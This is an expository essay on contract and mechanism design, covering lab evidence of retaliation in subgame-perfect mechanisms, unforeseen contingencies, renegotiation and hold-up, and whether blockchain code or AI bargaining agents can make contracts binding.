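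A Bank of England working paper, *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), objects that the relevant doubts are narrower, because people usually know their own preferences better than others do. That seems right for most trades, but the buyer in the example already knows his own value far better than the seller does, so this restriction alone does not make the three-stage game work.

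Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested the game in a laboratory in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2016). Even when both sides had perfect information, people lied in a substantial number of cases. Many of the lies came from people with pessimistic beliefs about their trading partners.

### Retaliation in the laboratory

A larger set of experiments gave evidence against the third premise, pure self-interest. In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021), sellers chose between low effort, which cost 30 and produced a good worth 120, and high effort, which cost 120 and produced a good worth 260. High effort raised the total gain from 90 to 140. Both sides saw the good's value, and the buyer then announced a value. The price rose by 15 each time the announced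 value rose by 20. For a good worth 260, a truthful buyer paid 190, and a buyer who announced 240 paid 175.

A challenge cost the buyer 250, and he could then buy the good for 5 more than the value he had announced. If he refused, there was no trade and the seller also paid 250. By the logic of the three-stage game, every seller should have chosen high effort and every buyer should have told the truth.

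The online appendix to the study (2021) reports that sellers chose high effort in only 57% of cases. Buyers understated the value slightly in 54% of cases after high effort and 61% after low effort. When buyers announced a value of 240 after high effort, sellers challenged only 18% of the time. *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014), an earlier version of the study, reports that buyers refused about 80% of the offers that followed a challenge.

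Refusing cost a buyer money. If he had announced 240 for a good worth 260, he could still gain 15 by accepting the test offer of 245. But refusing reduced the seller's result from 495 to −250, a difference of 745. A buyer who resented the challenge could thus take revenge for

15 / 745 ≈ 0.02,

or about two cents for every dollar of harm. Simple mistakes do not explain the pattern well, because a careless buyer would also accept offers that he ought to refuse. The 2014 version adds that people who had scored high on a questionnaire about returning unkindness, two weeks earlier, were more likely to tell small lies. They presumably knew that they would hit back.

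Sellers had good reason not to challenge. A seller who cares only about money should challenge an announcement of 240 only if she expects the buyer to refuse the test offer less than 43% of the time. If he refused 80% of the time, she would lose 101 on average by challenging, whereas she would earn 175 by letting the lie stand. After high effort, about 72% of the sellers who faced a small lie thought the buyer was unlikely to accept the test offer or would never accept it.

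The buyers' lies are harder to explain by money alone. With an 18% chance of a challenge, announcing 240 earned a buyer about 25 on average, while telling the truth earned 70 if the seller did not challenge it. Some buyers feared that she would challenge even the truth, and they were more likely to lie. Others probably underestimated the risk that a lie would be challenged.

Fehr and colleagues first tried simpler changes to the mechanism. When they cut all prices by 20 to make honesty more attractive, small lies after high effort fell to 16% and sellers chose high effort 75% of the time. But buyers still refused about four in five justified challenges. In the first five rounds, the average pair lost 7.9 in total, although it could have gained 90 without the mechanism. The 2014 version also tested lower fines, but only 34.5% of announcements were then truthful, and buyers still refused 65%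 of the offers that followed a challenge to a small lie. When pairs could choose whether to use the mechanism, only 35% kept the version with lower prices and 36% the one with lower fines.

The redesign that worked better used the sellers' resentment. Buyer and seller announce the value at the same time, and if they disagree, the seller immediately pays her fine. She then decides whether to challenge. She has already paid her fine, so a refusal costs her less, and she also has a grievance against a buyer who lied. With both fines at 250, a seller who cares only about money would challenge an announcement of 240 as long as she expected refusals less than 65% of the time, up from 43%. Revenge also costs the buyer more, about three cents per dollar of harm.

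Fehr and colleagues found high rates of truth-telling and efficiency with this design, so the failure of the first mechanism does not rule out the whole approach. But for some combinations of resentful buyers and sellers, the redesign brings back an equilibrium in which both announce the same false value, even where the original game would have produced the truth. Removing every opportunity for revenge means that neither side's report can affect the other's payoff. If both the buyer's value and the seller's cost can vary, the only contracts that meet this condition fix the price and quantity in advance, so they cannot reward a supplier for making the unit more valuable to the customer.

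### What hard evidence can do instead

The test offer works because a buyer values a good product more than a bad one. It cannot expose a developer who wants to build regardless of the environmental risk, because his preferences are the same whether the risk is high or low. For such cases, Banerjee and colleagues designed a mechanism in which each party simultaneously makes one report and submits one piece of evidence. It works even with just two parties, and truth is the only equilibrium outcome.

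The mechanism requires at least one party to have different evidence available in any two situations for which the contract prescribes different outcomes. The evidence need not prove the whole truth. For example, if a supplier can obtain a certain test log only for an adapted unit, that difference is enough in principle, provided the program can recognise a genuine log. The mechanism deals in turn with lies that the other party can refute, lies that only the liar could refute and lies that nobody can refute, setting payments that make each kind unprofitable.

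This approach avoids the sequential moves that made the three-stage game sensitive to doubt. It still uses the threat of fines and assumes that the parties know the true situation, but it works even when evidence is costly to produce, as long as whoever writes the contract knows an upper limit on the cost. The condition fails where the evidence is easy to forge.

### Would AI agents retaliate?

An AI agent that bargains for its owner may not fit the third premise any better than a person does. It may have no urge to punish anyone, but language models learn from human text and could reproduce human retaliation, and an owner can instruct an agent to retaliate. Accepting low offers in ordinary bargaining would be weak evidence that an agent would not retaliate after losing 250 to the other side.

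A better test would have AI agents play the game that Fehr and colleagues used, with their owners' money at stake. Experimenters could vary the cost of revenge around the threshold of two cents per dollar and count how often the agents refuse. They would also need to have agents play the seller, because a seller who expects revenge will not challenge a buyer, even one who would never retaliate. The results would have to hold across models, instructions and opponents, including people.

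Even a selfish buyer may want a vengeful agent if he can prove to the seller that it will refuse every test offer. In the example with values of 14 and 10, the seller then loses 9 by challenging and receives 10 by keeping quiet, so the buyer gets a good worth 14 for 10. The buyer gains from the commitment without the agent ever having to refuse an offer. The mechanism therefore works only if agents are selfish and buyers cannot commit to a refusal in advance. Publishing an agent's code could make such a commitment easier.

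A different mechanism could make use of agents that prefer honesty. *Mechanism Design with Blockchain Enforcement* (Matsushima and Noda, 2020) describes a "digital court", a program that uses the parties' own reports to decide whom to fine for breaking an agreement. With purely selfish parties, a wrong verdict can be an equilibrium, as it can for Apple and Corning. The court therefore lets each party report any number from 0 (innocent) to 1 (guilty) and fines parties whose reports differ. If some parties may be honest, a selfish party wants to match their reports too, so it reports something slightly closer to the truth than other selfish parties do. Because all selfish parties reason this way, their reports move step by step to the truth.

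The share of honest parties can be very small, but the other parties must believe that honest parties are more likely to exist than parties who prefer to lie. For AI agents, the relevant evidence would be how often they report a breach truthfully when their owners would profit from a lie and have told them to maximise profit.

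## Events nobody foresaw or could describe

A reporting mechanism needs a question, such as whether the unit is adapted or how much the glass is worth, and the parties have to write that question into the contract when they sign it. If they cannot describe the events that will matter, or have never thought of them, it is hard to see what question they could write.

### Four meanings of "unforeseen"

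Consider again the power plant that signs a long contract for coal. "Unforeseen" could refer to four different gaps in it:

- An earthquake could close the mine. Both sides know this, but they think it so unlikely that they leave it out.
- The coal could have too much of any of 20 impurities. That makes more than a million combinations, too many to price one by one.
- Someone will probably invent a better way to clean coal within ten years. The parties can estimate how much it would save them, but they cannot say what it will be.
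- Governments could put a price on carbon dioxide. A plant and a mine that signed in 1950 would probably never have thought of this.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, suggested a way to distinguish events the managers had considered, such as an earthquake, from those they had not, such as a carbon price. Telling the managers in 1950 that governments might or might not charge for carbon dioxide would have given them no evidence about whether governments would do so, but it could have led them to add a clause. The same remark about an earthquake would have changed nothing, because they had already considered it.

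In standard models of knowledge, a person who does not know something knows that he does not know it. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a basketball fan who has not heard how Vancouver did against Sacramento and knows that he hasn't. But if he has never imagined the NBA setting up a team in Toulouse, he neither knows whether it will happen nor knows that he doesn't know. They showed that standard models cannot represent this properly, because the models use the same list of possible states for the world and for what he thinks might happen.

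People can still suspect they have missed something. A plant manager may pay extra for the right to switch to another grade of coal, even if she can't name an event that would make her want it. David Kreps showed that one can describe such a person as if she had a list of possible future payoffs that aren't tied to any events.

### Filling in the description later

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that a list of possible payoffs may be all the parties need. The parties care about events only because of the payoffs, so they can sign a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know them.

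In a simple example from Tirole, a contract covers an invention that nobody has to describe beforehand. A company hires a researcher whose invention, if she makes one, will be worth 100 to it. The contract says that she will later describe a technique, and that the company will either take it for 70 or refuse it and pay nothing, with no further deals allowed. The company will accept a useful technique and refuse a useless one.

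In the general version, the parties number their future options and specify which number to choose, and at what price, for each possible pattern of payoffs. The plant and the mine might expect three ways of cleaning coal, which would save 9, 4 and nothing, and agree to use the one that saves 9. Later, one party lists the actual methods and matches them to the numbers. The other can challenge the list, and fines discourage both from lying. In a simpler variant, one party proposes a single method, and the other either accepts it or pays a small fee to start the full procedure.

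Maskin and Tirole's irrelevance theorem states that parties who cannot describe events in advance can do as well as parties who can, under these main conditions:

- At signing, they know the possible payoffs, how likely each is and how their investments affect the odds.
- Both learn what has happened before they trade.
- A court can check afterwards whether a proposed action is feasible.
- They can commit themselves not to renegotiate, and they can describe a fallback, such as no trade, that is worse for both.
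- The contract they want is efficient, and it treats two situations alike if they differ only in details that do not affect anyone's preferences.

Maskin and Tirole illustrate the last condition with a worker who makes a widget. Effort makes good quality more likely and also turns the widget blue, while a careless worker's widget is red. Nobody cares about the colour. If the parties could foresee it, they could pay for blue widgets and protect a careful worker from bad luck. Otherwise, his pay has to depend on quality, and he bears some risk. Asking about the colour afterwards does not help, because by then it makes no difference to what anyone wants. In a code-enforced contract, a timestamp or a log entry could be a similar sign of effort, but the parties would have to name it in advance.

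Maskin and Tirole found that nearly all the models in the literature met this last condition. The theorem therefore undermined a common explanation for incomplete contracts, but it does not imply that the parties can write a perfect one. If nobody can verify how hard the researcher worked, the parties may still lose something, and describing the invention in advance would not have reduced that loss.

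A program could store the payoff numbers and wait for the description, but someone would still have to check what the researcher delivers.

### A price that rewards both investments

*On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) illustrates the theorem with a seller and a buyer. The seller invests e1 in research that raises the value v of a good to the buyer, and the buyer invests e2 in a component that lowers the seller's production cost c. They cannot describe the good or the component when they sign the contract. No court can verify v, c or either investment, but both parties learn v and c before they trade.

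Under the contract, the seller reports c and the buyer reports v, with challenges and fines to deter lies. The price is then

price = v + c + k,

where k is a constant that they agree on at signing. This leaves the two sides with

seller: price − c − e1 = v + k − e1

buyer: v − price − e2 = −c − k − e2.

The seller thus receives the full value of her research, and the buyer keeps the full saving from his component.

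Suppose the seller's research costs 8 and raises the buyer's value v from 10 to 22, the buyer's component costs 2 and lowers the seller's production cost c from 9 to 5, and k is −10. If both invest, the price is 17, the seller earns 17 − 5 − 8 = 4 and the buyer gains 22 − 17 − 2 = 3. If the seller skips the research, the price falls to 5 and she earns nothing. If the buyer skips the component, the price rises to 21 and he gains only 1. Both therefore invest, although the contract does not specify what either will make.

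### Objections to the theorem

If the parties can renegotiate, the researcher's contract fails. The company can refuse an invention worth 100 by pretending it is useless, then bargain for it. If they split the gain equally, the company pays 50 instead of the agreed 70. A lower price, such as 30, fails too, because the researcher can offer something useless, wait for the refusal and then sell the real invention for 50. Tirole showed that more elaborate contracts can give the researcher less than half the value, but none can give her more. If she needs more than half to work hard enough, the parties gain nothing from signing a contract.

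In *Complexity and Renegotiation* (1999), Segal considered a deal in which only one of *n* possible trades will turn out to be efficient. If the parties cannot prevent renegotiation, then as *n* grows, the outcome of any long-term contract approaches what they would get by waiting to contract until they trade. Oliver Hart and John Moore reached a similar conclusion that year.

Maskin replied that these results assume the parties do not mind risk. Suppose a seller has 100 and values money by its square root. A fair coin toss for 96 leaves her with 4 or 196. The average of the square roots is (2 + 14) / 2 = 8, which is the square root of 64, so the toss is as bad for her as a fine of 36. If the buyer takes the other side of the toss, he gains nothing on average. The toss can therefore punish her for a false challenge without giving him a reason to defeat an honest one. The two might agree to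 cancel the toss before it happens, but if the stakes are high enough, she would have to pay him so much to agree that a false challenge would still leave her worse off.

The proof that this works in theory allows payments of any size, but a seller with 100 cannot lose more than 100, and a fair coin toss for that amount is only as bad for her as a fine of 50. A program faces a tighter limit because it can take only what the parties have deposited. A large company may also be almost indifferent to risk on a small contract.

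Another objection concerns what the parties know. Maskin and Tirole assumed that both learn what has happened, but conjectured that the theorem would hold without this assumption. This is true if both parties have the same information when they sign. If one already knows more, the inability to describe events can matter.

The most serious doubt is whether people can forecast payoffs at all. Maskin himself conceded that this may be too much to expect, and Dekel and colleagues considered the assumption inappropriate for unforeseen events. But it is sometimes realistic. Dekel and colleagues point out that a commuter who knows roughly how long each route takes can choose one without listing every possible cause of delay. Parties who have made many similar deals may similarly know their likely gains and losses. The theorem could cover the new method of cleaning coal, but it is of little use for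 the carbon price, because the managers in 1950 could not have estimated its effect from past deals.

### How much an algorithm can describe

The theorem relies on people to supply the missing description later. A contract that has to run without them must contain the description from the start. *Incomplete written contracts* (Anderlini and Felli, 1994) examines what this rules out by treating a written contract as an algorithm that takes the state of the world (everything relevant about the situation) and works out what the parties must do.

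In *Describability and Agency Problems* (1993), Anderlini and Felli described a contract as a procedure for turning evidence into a payment. The evidence is a possibly endless list of 0s and 1s, each showing whether some characteristic is present. The contract specifies which digits to read first and which to read next, depending on what the earlier ones show. The procedure must stop after a finite number of steps and set a payment. Two situations that match in every digit it reads must lead to the same payment.

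This restriction often makes very little difference. Suppose the ideal payment is $1,000 times a quality score between 0 and 1. A contract that uses only the first ten binary digits of the score underpays by less than a dollar. With 15 digits, the error is at most about three cents. More generally, if small differences in the situation have only small effects on the parties, they can write a finite contract that comes as close to the ideal as they like.

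The approximation can fail if the benefit jumps at a value that cannot be written exactly in a finite number of digits. In one of Anderlini and Felli's examples, the best written contract then depends on neither the agent's action nor the result. Parties can often avoid this by setting the limit slightly on the safe side of that value.

The 1994 paper also found that contracts become incomplete if the parties must use an algorithm to choose the contract as well as to carry it out. An AI agent that negotiates for its owner would meet that condition, since the agent is a program.

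### An event that no finite contract can capture

Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli (2003), in *Undescribable Contingencies*, looked for events that a contract cannot even approximate. In their model, there is an endless sequence of possible states, s1, s2, s3 and so on. Each state is an endless list of features, marked 1 if present and 0 if absent. The probability of an event is its long-run share of the sequence, so the even-numbered states together have a probability of 1/2. The main definitions are:

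- A **finite description** combines a finite number of statements, each about whether one feature is present, using "and", "or" and "not".
- A **finite contract** makes payments depend only on events that have finite descriptions.
- An event Z is **undescribable** if its probability is strictly between 0 and 1 and P(Z | A) = P(Z) for every event A that has a finite description and a positive probability.

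The parties therefore learn nothing about whether Z has occurred from checking any finite number of features. Al-Najjar and colleagues proved that such events can have any probability between 0 and 1.

One of their examples puts the odd-numbered states in Z and the even-numbered states outside it. Every state in Z has only 0s from some point on, and every state outside Z has only 1s from some point on. Before that point, the features run through all possible patterns. For the first eight states, the first two features are:

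| Features 1 and 2 | State in Z | State outside Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | s1 | s8 |
| 1, 0 | s3 | s6 |
| 0, 1 | s5 | s4 |
| 1, 1 | s7 | s2 |

Among the first eight states, each pattern of the two features a contract uses occurs once in Z and once outside it. Adding the third feature would separate these eight states, but among the first 16, each pattern of three features again occurs once in Z and once outside it. The chance of Z remains one half however many features the contract uses.

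Suppose one party receives an income of 1 if Z occurs, and the other receives it if Z does not. Both dislike risk, so they would like to share the income. But a payment that depends on a finite number of features goes to the wrong party half the time, so it does not reduce the risk. Al-Najjar and colleagues proved that the best finite contract here requires no payments, which is the same as having no contract.

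The result requires an unusual kind of probability, in which each state has a probability of zero but all the states together have a probability of one. Under the ordinary rules, the probabilities of the separate states in an endless list must add up to the probability of the whole list. Al-Najjar and colleagues proved that, under those rules, finite descriptions can come as close as desired to any event of this sort. Perfectly undescribable events are therefore an idealisation, but an adequate description may still be too long to be practical.

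The example also depends on the available vocabulary. "The state has an odd number" describes Z in a few words, but the number is not one of the features the parties can use. A new sensor or technical term could make an event easy to describe.

Al-Najjar and colleagues add that finite contracts include everything a computer can carry out, which is true if programs must stop for every conceivable list of features. In the example, a program with no time limit could do better by reading until it found a run of 0s or 1s too long to be a coincidence. But Ethereum limits the number of steps a program can take in a transaction, so a contract there cannot read indefinitely.

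People often recognise things they cannot define. In a 1964 obscenity case, Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court said he might never succeed in defining hard-core pornography, but added, "I know it when I see it". In a later version of their paper, *Undescribable Events* (2003), Al-Najjar and colleagues compare this to university tenure. A department could promise tenure to anyone with a certain number of papers in top journals, but they knew of no research department in the United States with a full set of rules like this. Committees judge each case when it comes up. The facts may be verifiable by then, so the only difficulty is writing the rule beforehand.

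### Default branches and courts

When a situation arises that nobody listed, a program keeps running and executes its default branch, the instruction that follows "otherwise". For example, a lock may stop a car while it is moving at speed.

In *Transatlantic Financing Corp. v. United States* (1966), the American government chartered a ship to carry wheat to Iran. Six days after it sailed, Egypt closed the Suez Canal, and the ship had to go around the Cape of Good Hope. Suppose a program had held the carrier's fee, set to pay it if the wheat arrived within 30 days and refund it otherwise. If the ship arrived on day 40, the government would get both the wheat and a refund. If the program instead paid by default, the carrier would collect even if the ship sank. If it held the money until both sides agreed, either could withhold agreement to extract concessions from the other.

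A court has more options. It can enforce the contract as written, supply a missing term (gap filling), or excuse a party from performing. In the actual case, the carrier sued for its extra costs and lost.

In *Courts of Law and Unforeseen Contingencies*, Anderlini, Felli and Postlewaite modelled a court that can only enforce a contract or void it. The seller dislikes risk and may face a much higher cost than normal. The buyer does not mind risk and can invest to raise the good's value to him. That value also rises with the seller's cost, so trade is always worthwhile. The court can tell how large the extra cost could be, but not whether it has arisen.

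If the court voids the contract, the parties agree on a new price. By then the seller has all the bargaining power, so she is safe from the extra cost, but she also takes the return on the buyer's investment. If the court enforces a share *h* of contracts, and an investment of *e* adds *Re* to the good's value at a cost of *w(e)*, the buyer invests up to the point where

w′(e) = hR.

The more often the court voids contracts, the less the buyer invests.

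Suppose *R* is 10 and *w(e)* is 5*e*². The buyer then chooses *e* = *h*, and the investment produces a net gain of 10*h* − 5*h*². Suppose also that 10% of contracts carry an extreme risk and 40% a moderate one, and that removing the risk is worth 4 in each extreme case and 0.5 in each moderate case. The average results per contract are:

| The court voids | Gain from investment | Value of insurance | Total |
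|---|---|---|---|
| No contracts | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Those with extreme risk | 4.95 | 0.40 | 5.35 |
| Those with extreme or moderate risk | 3.75 | 0.60 | 4.35 |

Anderlini and colleagues proved that the best rule in their model is always for the court to void only contracts with extreme risk, those above a threshold, and enforce the rest. The benefit comes from what future parties expect, since voiding the contract before the court only moves money from one side to the other.

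Sometimes there is little investment to protect. In *Krell v. Henry* (1903), a man had rented rooms overlooking the route of Edward VII's coronation procession. The king fell ill, and the court released the man from the contract. Anderlini and colleagues saw no significant investment on either side and thought the decision had more to do with fairness than with efficiency.

The parties can write their own excuse for not performing, usually called a force majeure clause. It may list wars and natural disasters and then add any other cause beyond a party's reasonable control. But half an inch of snow is also beyond anyone's control, as Anderlini and colleagues point out, so someone has to decide how serious an event must be to excuse a party.

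A program could refer such cases to an arbitrator. But it cannot recognise an event that nobody listed, so one of the parties has to report it. If reporting is free, a seller who regrets the price can call the snow a disaster, and the buyer has to worry about his investment again. If reporting requires a large deposit, a seller facing a real disaster may be unable to pay it.

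## Renegotiation and contracts that cannot be changed

Parties facing a disaster do not always need a court or an arbitrator, because they can agree on new terms themselves. Such renegotiation can repair a contract that no longer fits the circumstances, but it also makes hold-up possible.

### The fishermen at Pyramid Harbor

In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), a cannery company hired fishermen in San Francisco to catch salmon in Alaska. Each man would earn $50 for the season plus two cents per fish. Once the company had shipped them to Pyramid Harbor, they refused to fish for less than $100 plus the two cents, and the company agreed. A district court upheld the new terms. An appeals court reversed the decision because the fishermen had offered only what they already owed in return for the raise.

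Holden and Malani, drawing on research by the legal scholar Debora Threedy, describe the facts as unclear. The company was using a new type of net that could last more than one season. The fishermen had learned never to reuse nets, so they may honestly have thought the new ones would reduce their catch. But they had also met men at the harbor who earned twice as much, and the catch that year was exceptionally large.

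The same price increase can save a deal in one case and exploit the buyer in another. Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay 15 for a part worth 22 to him. If the seller's cost unexpectedly rises from 10 to 18, she would rather default than deliver at 15, even though the part is still worth more to the buyer than it costs her to supply. A new price of 20 saves the deal and gives each side a gain of 2. But if her cost is still 10 and the buyer has no time to find another seller, she can demand the same 20 by threatening not to deliver. A court can tell the two cases apart only if it can verify her cost.

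The appeals court applied the rule that a party gets nothing extra for promising to do what it already owes. This rule blocks both kinds of change. Most American courts have since abandoned it. They ask instead whether one side made an improper threat or whether circumstances changed, and they may be unable to verify either. The parties cannot avoid this problem with a clause that forbids all later changes, because American courts do not enforce such clauses.

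### An option to buy at 15

The supplier who can spend 8 to raise the value of a unit from 10 to 22 faces the same danger from the customer. In *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) had people play this game for money under several kinds of contract. In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) later had AI agents play it.

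In both experiments, the customer can see whether the supplier has adapted the unit, but no court can verify it. Where the customer is free to name a price, he makes one offer, which the supplier accepts or rejects. By then her 8 is gone, so she accepts almost anything. If we count his lowest offer as 0, her profits are:

| Terms | If she adapts the unit | If she does not | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
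| No contract | −8 | 0 | Does not adapt |
| Fixed price of 15 | 7 | 15 | Does not adapt |
| Binding option: the customer may buy at 15, and no other sale is possible | 7 | 0 | Adapts |
| Renegotiable option: the customer may buy at 15 or make a new offer | −8 | 0 | Does not adapt |

The fixed price fails because the supplier receives 15 whatever she delivers. The customer expects to pay 15 for a unit worth 10, so he refuses to sign.

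The binding option works like the contract that let a company take a researcher's invention for 70 or refuse it. The customer buys only if the unit is worth more than 15 to him, so the supplier has to adapt it to make a sale. Each side then earns 7, and no court or program has to check whether the supplier adapted the unit.

The option fails under renegotiation, as the researcher's contract did. The customer gains 7 by exercising the option but close to 22 by letting it lapse and then offering almost nothing for the adapted unit.

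### When an option survives renegotiation

Other investments are easier to protect. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995) showed that a simple option can lead to efficient investment despite renegotiation if the supplier holds it and a court can verify delivery. Suppose a part is worth 22 to the customer and costs the supplier 14 to make, but she can spend 8 on tools that reduce this cost to 4. The contract gives her the right to deliver the part for 15. With the tools she earns 15 − 4 − 8 = 3, and without them 15 − 14 = 1, so she buys them. The customer may propose a lower price, but she can ignore him and deliver. Without a contract, he would offer her only the production cost of 4, and she would lose the 8 she spent on tools.

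A right to deliver would not help with the adapted unit, because the supplier could deliver the basic unit and collect the same 15. In 1999, Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch studied investments like this one, which benefit the other party. They found that when the parties cannot rule out renegotiation, a contract may do no better than no contract at all.

Some investments benefit both sides. If the adapted unit were worth 9 in the supplier's own business, the customer would have to offer at least 9 for it, which would cover the supplier's cost of 8. Edlin and Hermalin showed in *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems* that options lead to the efficient result whenever this improvement in the investor's bargaining position outweighs the hold-up.

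The parties can also set the rules of later bargaining in advance. Holden and Malani apply a 1994 mechanism by Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Patrick Rey to their hypothetical deal between Apple and Corning. Each company can invest 5. Apple's investment raises the glass's value to Apple from 32 to 40, and Corning's lowers its production cost from 16 to 10. Apple may make one final offer. Corning can accept it or insist on a default trade, in which it receives 23⅓ and must supply the glass with probability 5/6.

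Apple offers Corning just enough to match what it would get under the default. There, Corning's investment would save it 5/6 × 6 = 5 on average, which covers the cost of investing. Apple keeps the rest, including the full 8 from its own investment. Both companies are therefore willing to invest, provided Apple cannot make a second offer and Corning can enforce the default.

The supplier's earnings from an adapted unit depend largely on when the option expires. In the game above, it lapses before the customer makes his offer. Suppose instead that he makes an offer first and can still buy at 15 if the supplier rejects it. She can now safely reject an offer of 1 for an adapted unit, because he would rather pay 15 than go without something worth 22. He would never pay 15 for a basic unit, so she has to accept his low offer. She therefore earns 7 by adapting and almost nothing otherwise.

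Lyon and Rasmusen (2001), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation in Complex Environments*, criticised Hart and Moore's pessimistic result of 1999 on similar grounds. They argued that the result assumes one party can extract money by threatening to do something that would hurt both. Without this assumption, a simple buyer's option works even in very complex situations.

A program can easily keep an option open, but it cannot make the customer use it. If he can wait longer than the supplier, he may hold out for less than 15. *Simple efficient contracts in complex environments* (Evans, 2008) models bargaining that can go on forever. One party sets the terms of trade, and the other has a permanent option to accept them. Efficient investment is then generally possible in equilibrium, but the contract does not guarantee it because the bargaining has several equilibria.

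### Penalties that nobody can cancel

The binding option does not depend on such luck in bargaining, but it requires a ban on later offers that the parties cannot lift. Holden and Malani's central claim is that code can supply this ban. They argue that a program on a blockchain can impose damages that the parties cannot renegotiate and that a court can neither stop nor reverse.

The penalty has to go to outsiders, because the parties could otherwise bargain over it. Holden and Malani propose that the program send the money to randomly generated accounts and publish their private keys, so that anyone on the network can take it. The supplier and the customer could use the same method to give away his deposit if he makes a second offer.

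But the unit itself is not on the blockchain, so the customer can let the option lapse and then buy the unit for a small amount of cash, which the program does not record. If the cash price is close to zero, he gains 22 instead of the 7 he would get from using the option, so only an expected penalty of more than 15 deters him. If the program detects half of such sales, the deposit has to be more than 30, which exceeds the unit's value of 22.

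The parties can also leave the first contract alone and undo its effect with a second one. In Holden and Malani's example, Apple pays Corning the full agreed price for one order of glass, then demands a discount on the next order equal to what it could have gained by hold-up on the first. They suggest that the program could treat any later sale at a lower price as a violation, though this would also punish an honest discount after Corning's costs fell. Or the parties could give the program access to their messages and bank accounts. Holden and Malani acknowledge that it would still miss in-person conversations between employees, and some banks do not offer such access. A company could also make the second deal through a subsidiary that the program does not monitor.

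A court has little power over the ledger, but it has power over the companies. If Apple loses 100 to the program, a judge could order Corning to repay it, which would remove the deterrent. Holden and Malani propose that the program raise the penalty by whatever the court awards. If the award is D, Apple forfeits 100 + D and is still 100 worse off. This works if the award is fixed and made while the program still holds Apple's money. But if the judge orders Corning to repay the whole penalty, however large, the program would use up Apple's deposit without restoring the deterrent, because each increase in the penalty raises the award equally.

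Many programs are also easier to change than the theory assumes. *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture* (Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes, 2023) studied contracts that one party can replace at will. A 2021 draft by Brzustowski and colleagues cited a count in which 12 of the 15 most popular decentralised finance protocols (blockchain programs for services such as lending and trading) had "admin keys", which give their issuers continuing control. Issuers have good reason to keep such keys, because they may need to fix bugs, respond to new kinds of attack or adapt to changes in regulation. But a supplier who relies on a binding option has to know who holds the key, because the option is not binding if the customer holds it.

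Even after the keys are removed, the terms can still be changed by changing the blockchain. In 2016, an attacker diverted $50–60 million from The DAO, a crowdfunding fund built from programs on Ethereum. Most of the network's participants adopted a new version of the ledger that reversed the theft, while a minority kept the old one. Vatiero warns in *Smart contracts vs incomplete contracts* that a coalition of customers with enough computing power could cancel fines for hold-up in the same way. That seems unlikely for an ordinary sale, because few people would split a network over a deposit of 30, but it could matter if thousands of contracts contained the same fine.

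Holden and Malani's claim is therefore strongest for deals in which the program controls both the money and the thing sold, so the parties cannot trade outside it. The claim is weaker for physical goods and services, which the hold-up problem usually involves.

### The cost of being unable to adapt

Vatiero's main objection is that a contract nobody can change prevents hold-up but also stops the parties from fixing its terms. He adapts Szabo's example of a car lock to a rental. The car's owner has an accident and needs to get to a hospital at once. The renter wants to drive her there, but he does not have enough money in his digital wallet, so the lock keeps the car from starting even though both of them want it to. Under a paper contract, they would drive off and settle the payment later.

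A button that lets the owner release the car would solve this problem. But for the adapted unit, a button that let both parties cancel the ban on new offers would bring hold-up back. The customer would demand that the supplier press it, and she would have little reason to refuse once she had spent her 8.

Vatiero also discusses *Aluminum Co. v. Essex Group*, in which the aluminum producer Alcoa had agreed to a price that rose with an index of wholesale prices. When the price of oil rose in 1973–74, the cost of Alcoa's electricity rose much faster than the index. The court ruled that the parties had meant the clause to follow Alcoa's costs and adjusted the price, whereas a program would have continued to use the index.

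Courts are also slow and expensive, and they make mistakes. Vatiero concludes that code may be the cheaper choice where the legal system works badly, and a paper contract where it works well. How often circumstances change matters too. Suppose that, with probability *q*, delivering the unit turns out to cost 17, and the supplier may then walk away. The two kinds of terms produce these total gains on average:

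- **Binding option.** The supplier adapts the unit. The deal normally yields 22 − 8 = 14, but if delivery costs 17, she will not deliver for 15 and the 8 is wasted. The average is 14(1 − *q*) − 8*q* = 14 − 22*q*.
- **Renegotiable option.** The supplier does not adapt the unit. The deal normally yields 10, and if delivery costs 17, there is no sale. The average is 10 − 10*q*.

The binding option is better only if *q* is less than 1/3. Holden and Malani accept this trade-off and advise parties to lock in their original terms only if they expect to lose more from hold-up than from inflexibility.

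### Programs that keep secrets

Brzustowski and colleagues found that a program can restrain its owner even if she is free to replace it. They examined a problem Ronald Coase described in 1972, in which a seller of a durable good wants to charge a high price, but buyers wait because they expect her to lower it later. If she can change the price often, she sells quickly at a price close to the lowest value any buyer puts on the good.

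In their model, the buyer reports to the program what the good is worth to him, and the seller does not see the report. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the good is worth 10 to him and a 20% chance that it is worth 4. If he reports 10, he gets the good immediately with a probability of 5/6, at a price of 5.20. If he reports 4, he gets nothing at first. If no sale takes place, the chance that his value is 10 falls to 40%. In each later period, the program sells him the good with a fixed probability, at the value he reported.

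If waiting reduces the value of these later sales by a third, the seller can expect

2/3 × (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4) ≈ 4.27

by keeping the program. If she replaces it, she loses the buyer's answer, and the most she can then expect is 4. She therefore keeps it. Including the first period, she earns about 4.9 instead of the 4 that Coase's argument predicts. The buyer has no reason to lie, because a buyer who values the good at 10 gains 4 on average from either answer.

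Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2025), in *Mediated Renegotiation*, went further and designed mechanisms that create private information to deter renegotiation. They showed that programs on a public blockchain can run these mechanisms without a trusted third party. Neither approach directly protects the adapted unit. The supplier and the customer both know what it is worth, so the customer loses no information by abandoning the old contract.

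### What people do with a renegotiable option

According to the theory, a renegotiable option is no better for the seller than no contract. Hoppe and Schmitz tested this in an experiment with 960 participants. The seller invested in 41.5% of pairs without a contract, 67.2% with the renegotiable option, and 90.9% with the binding option.

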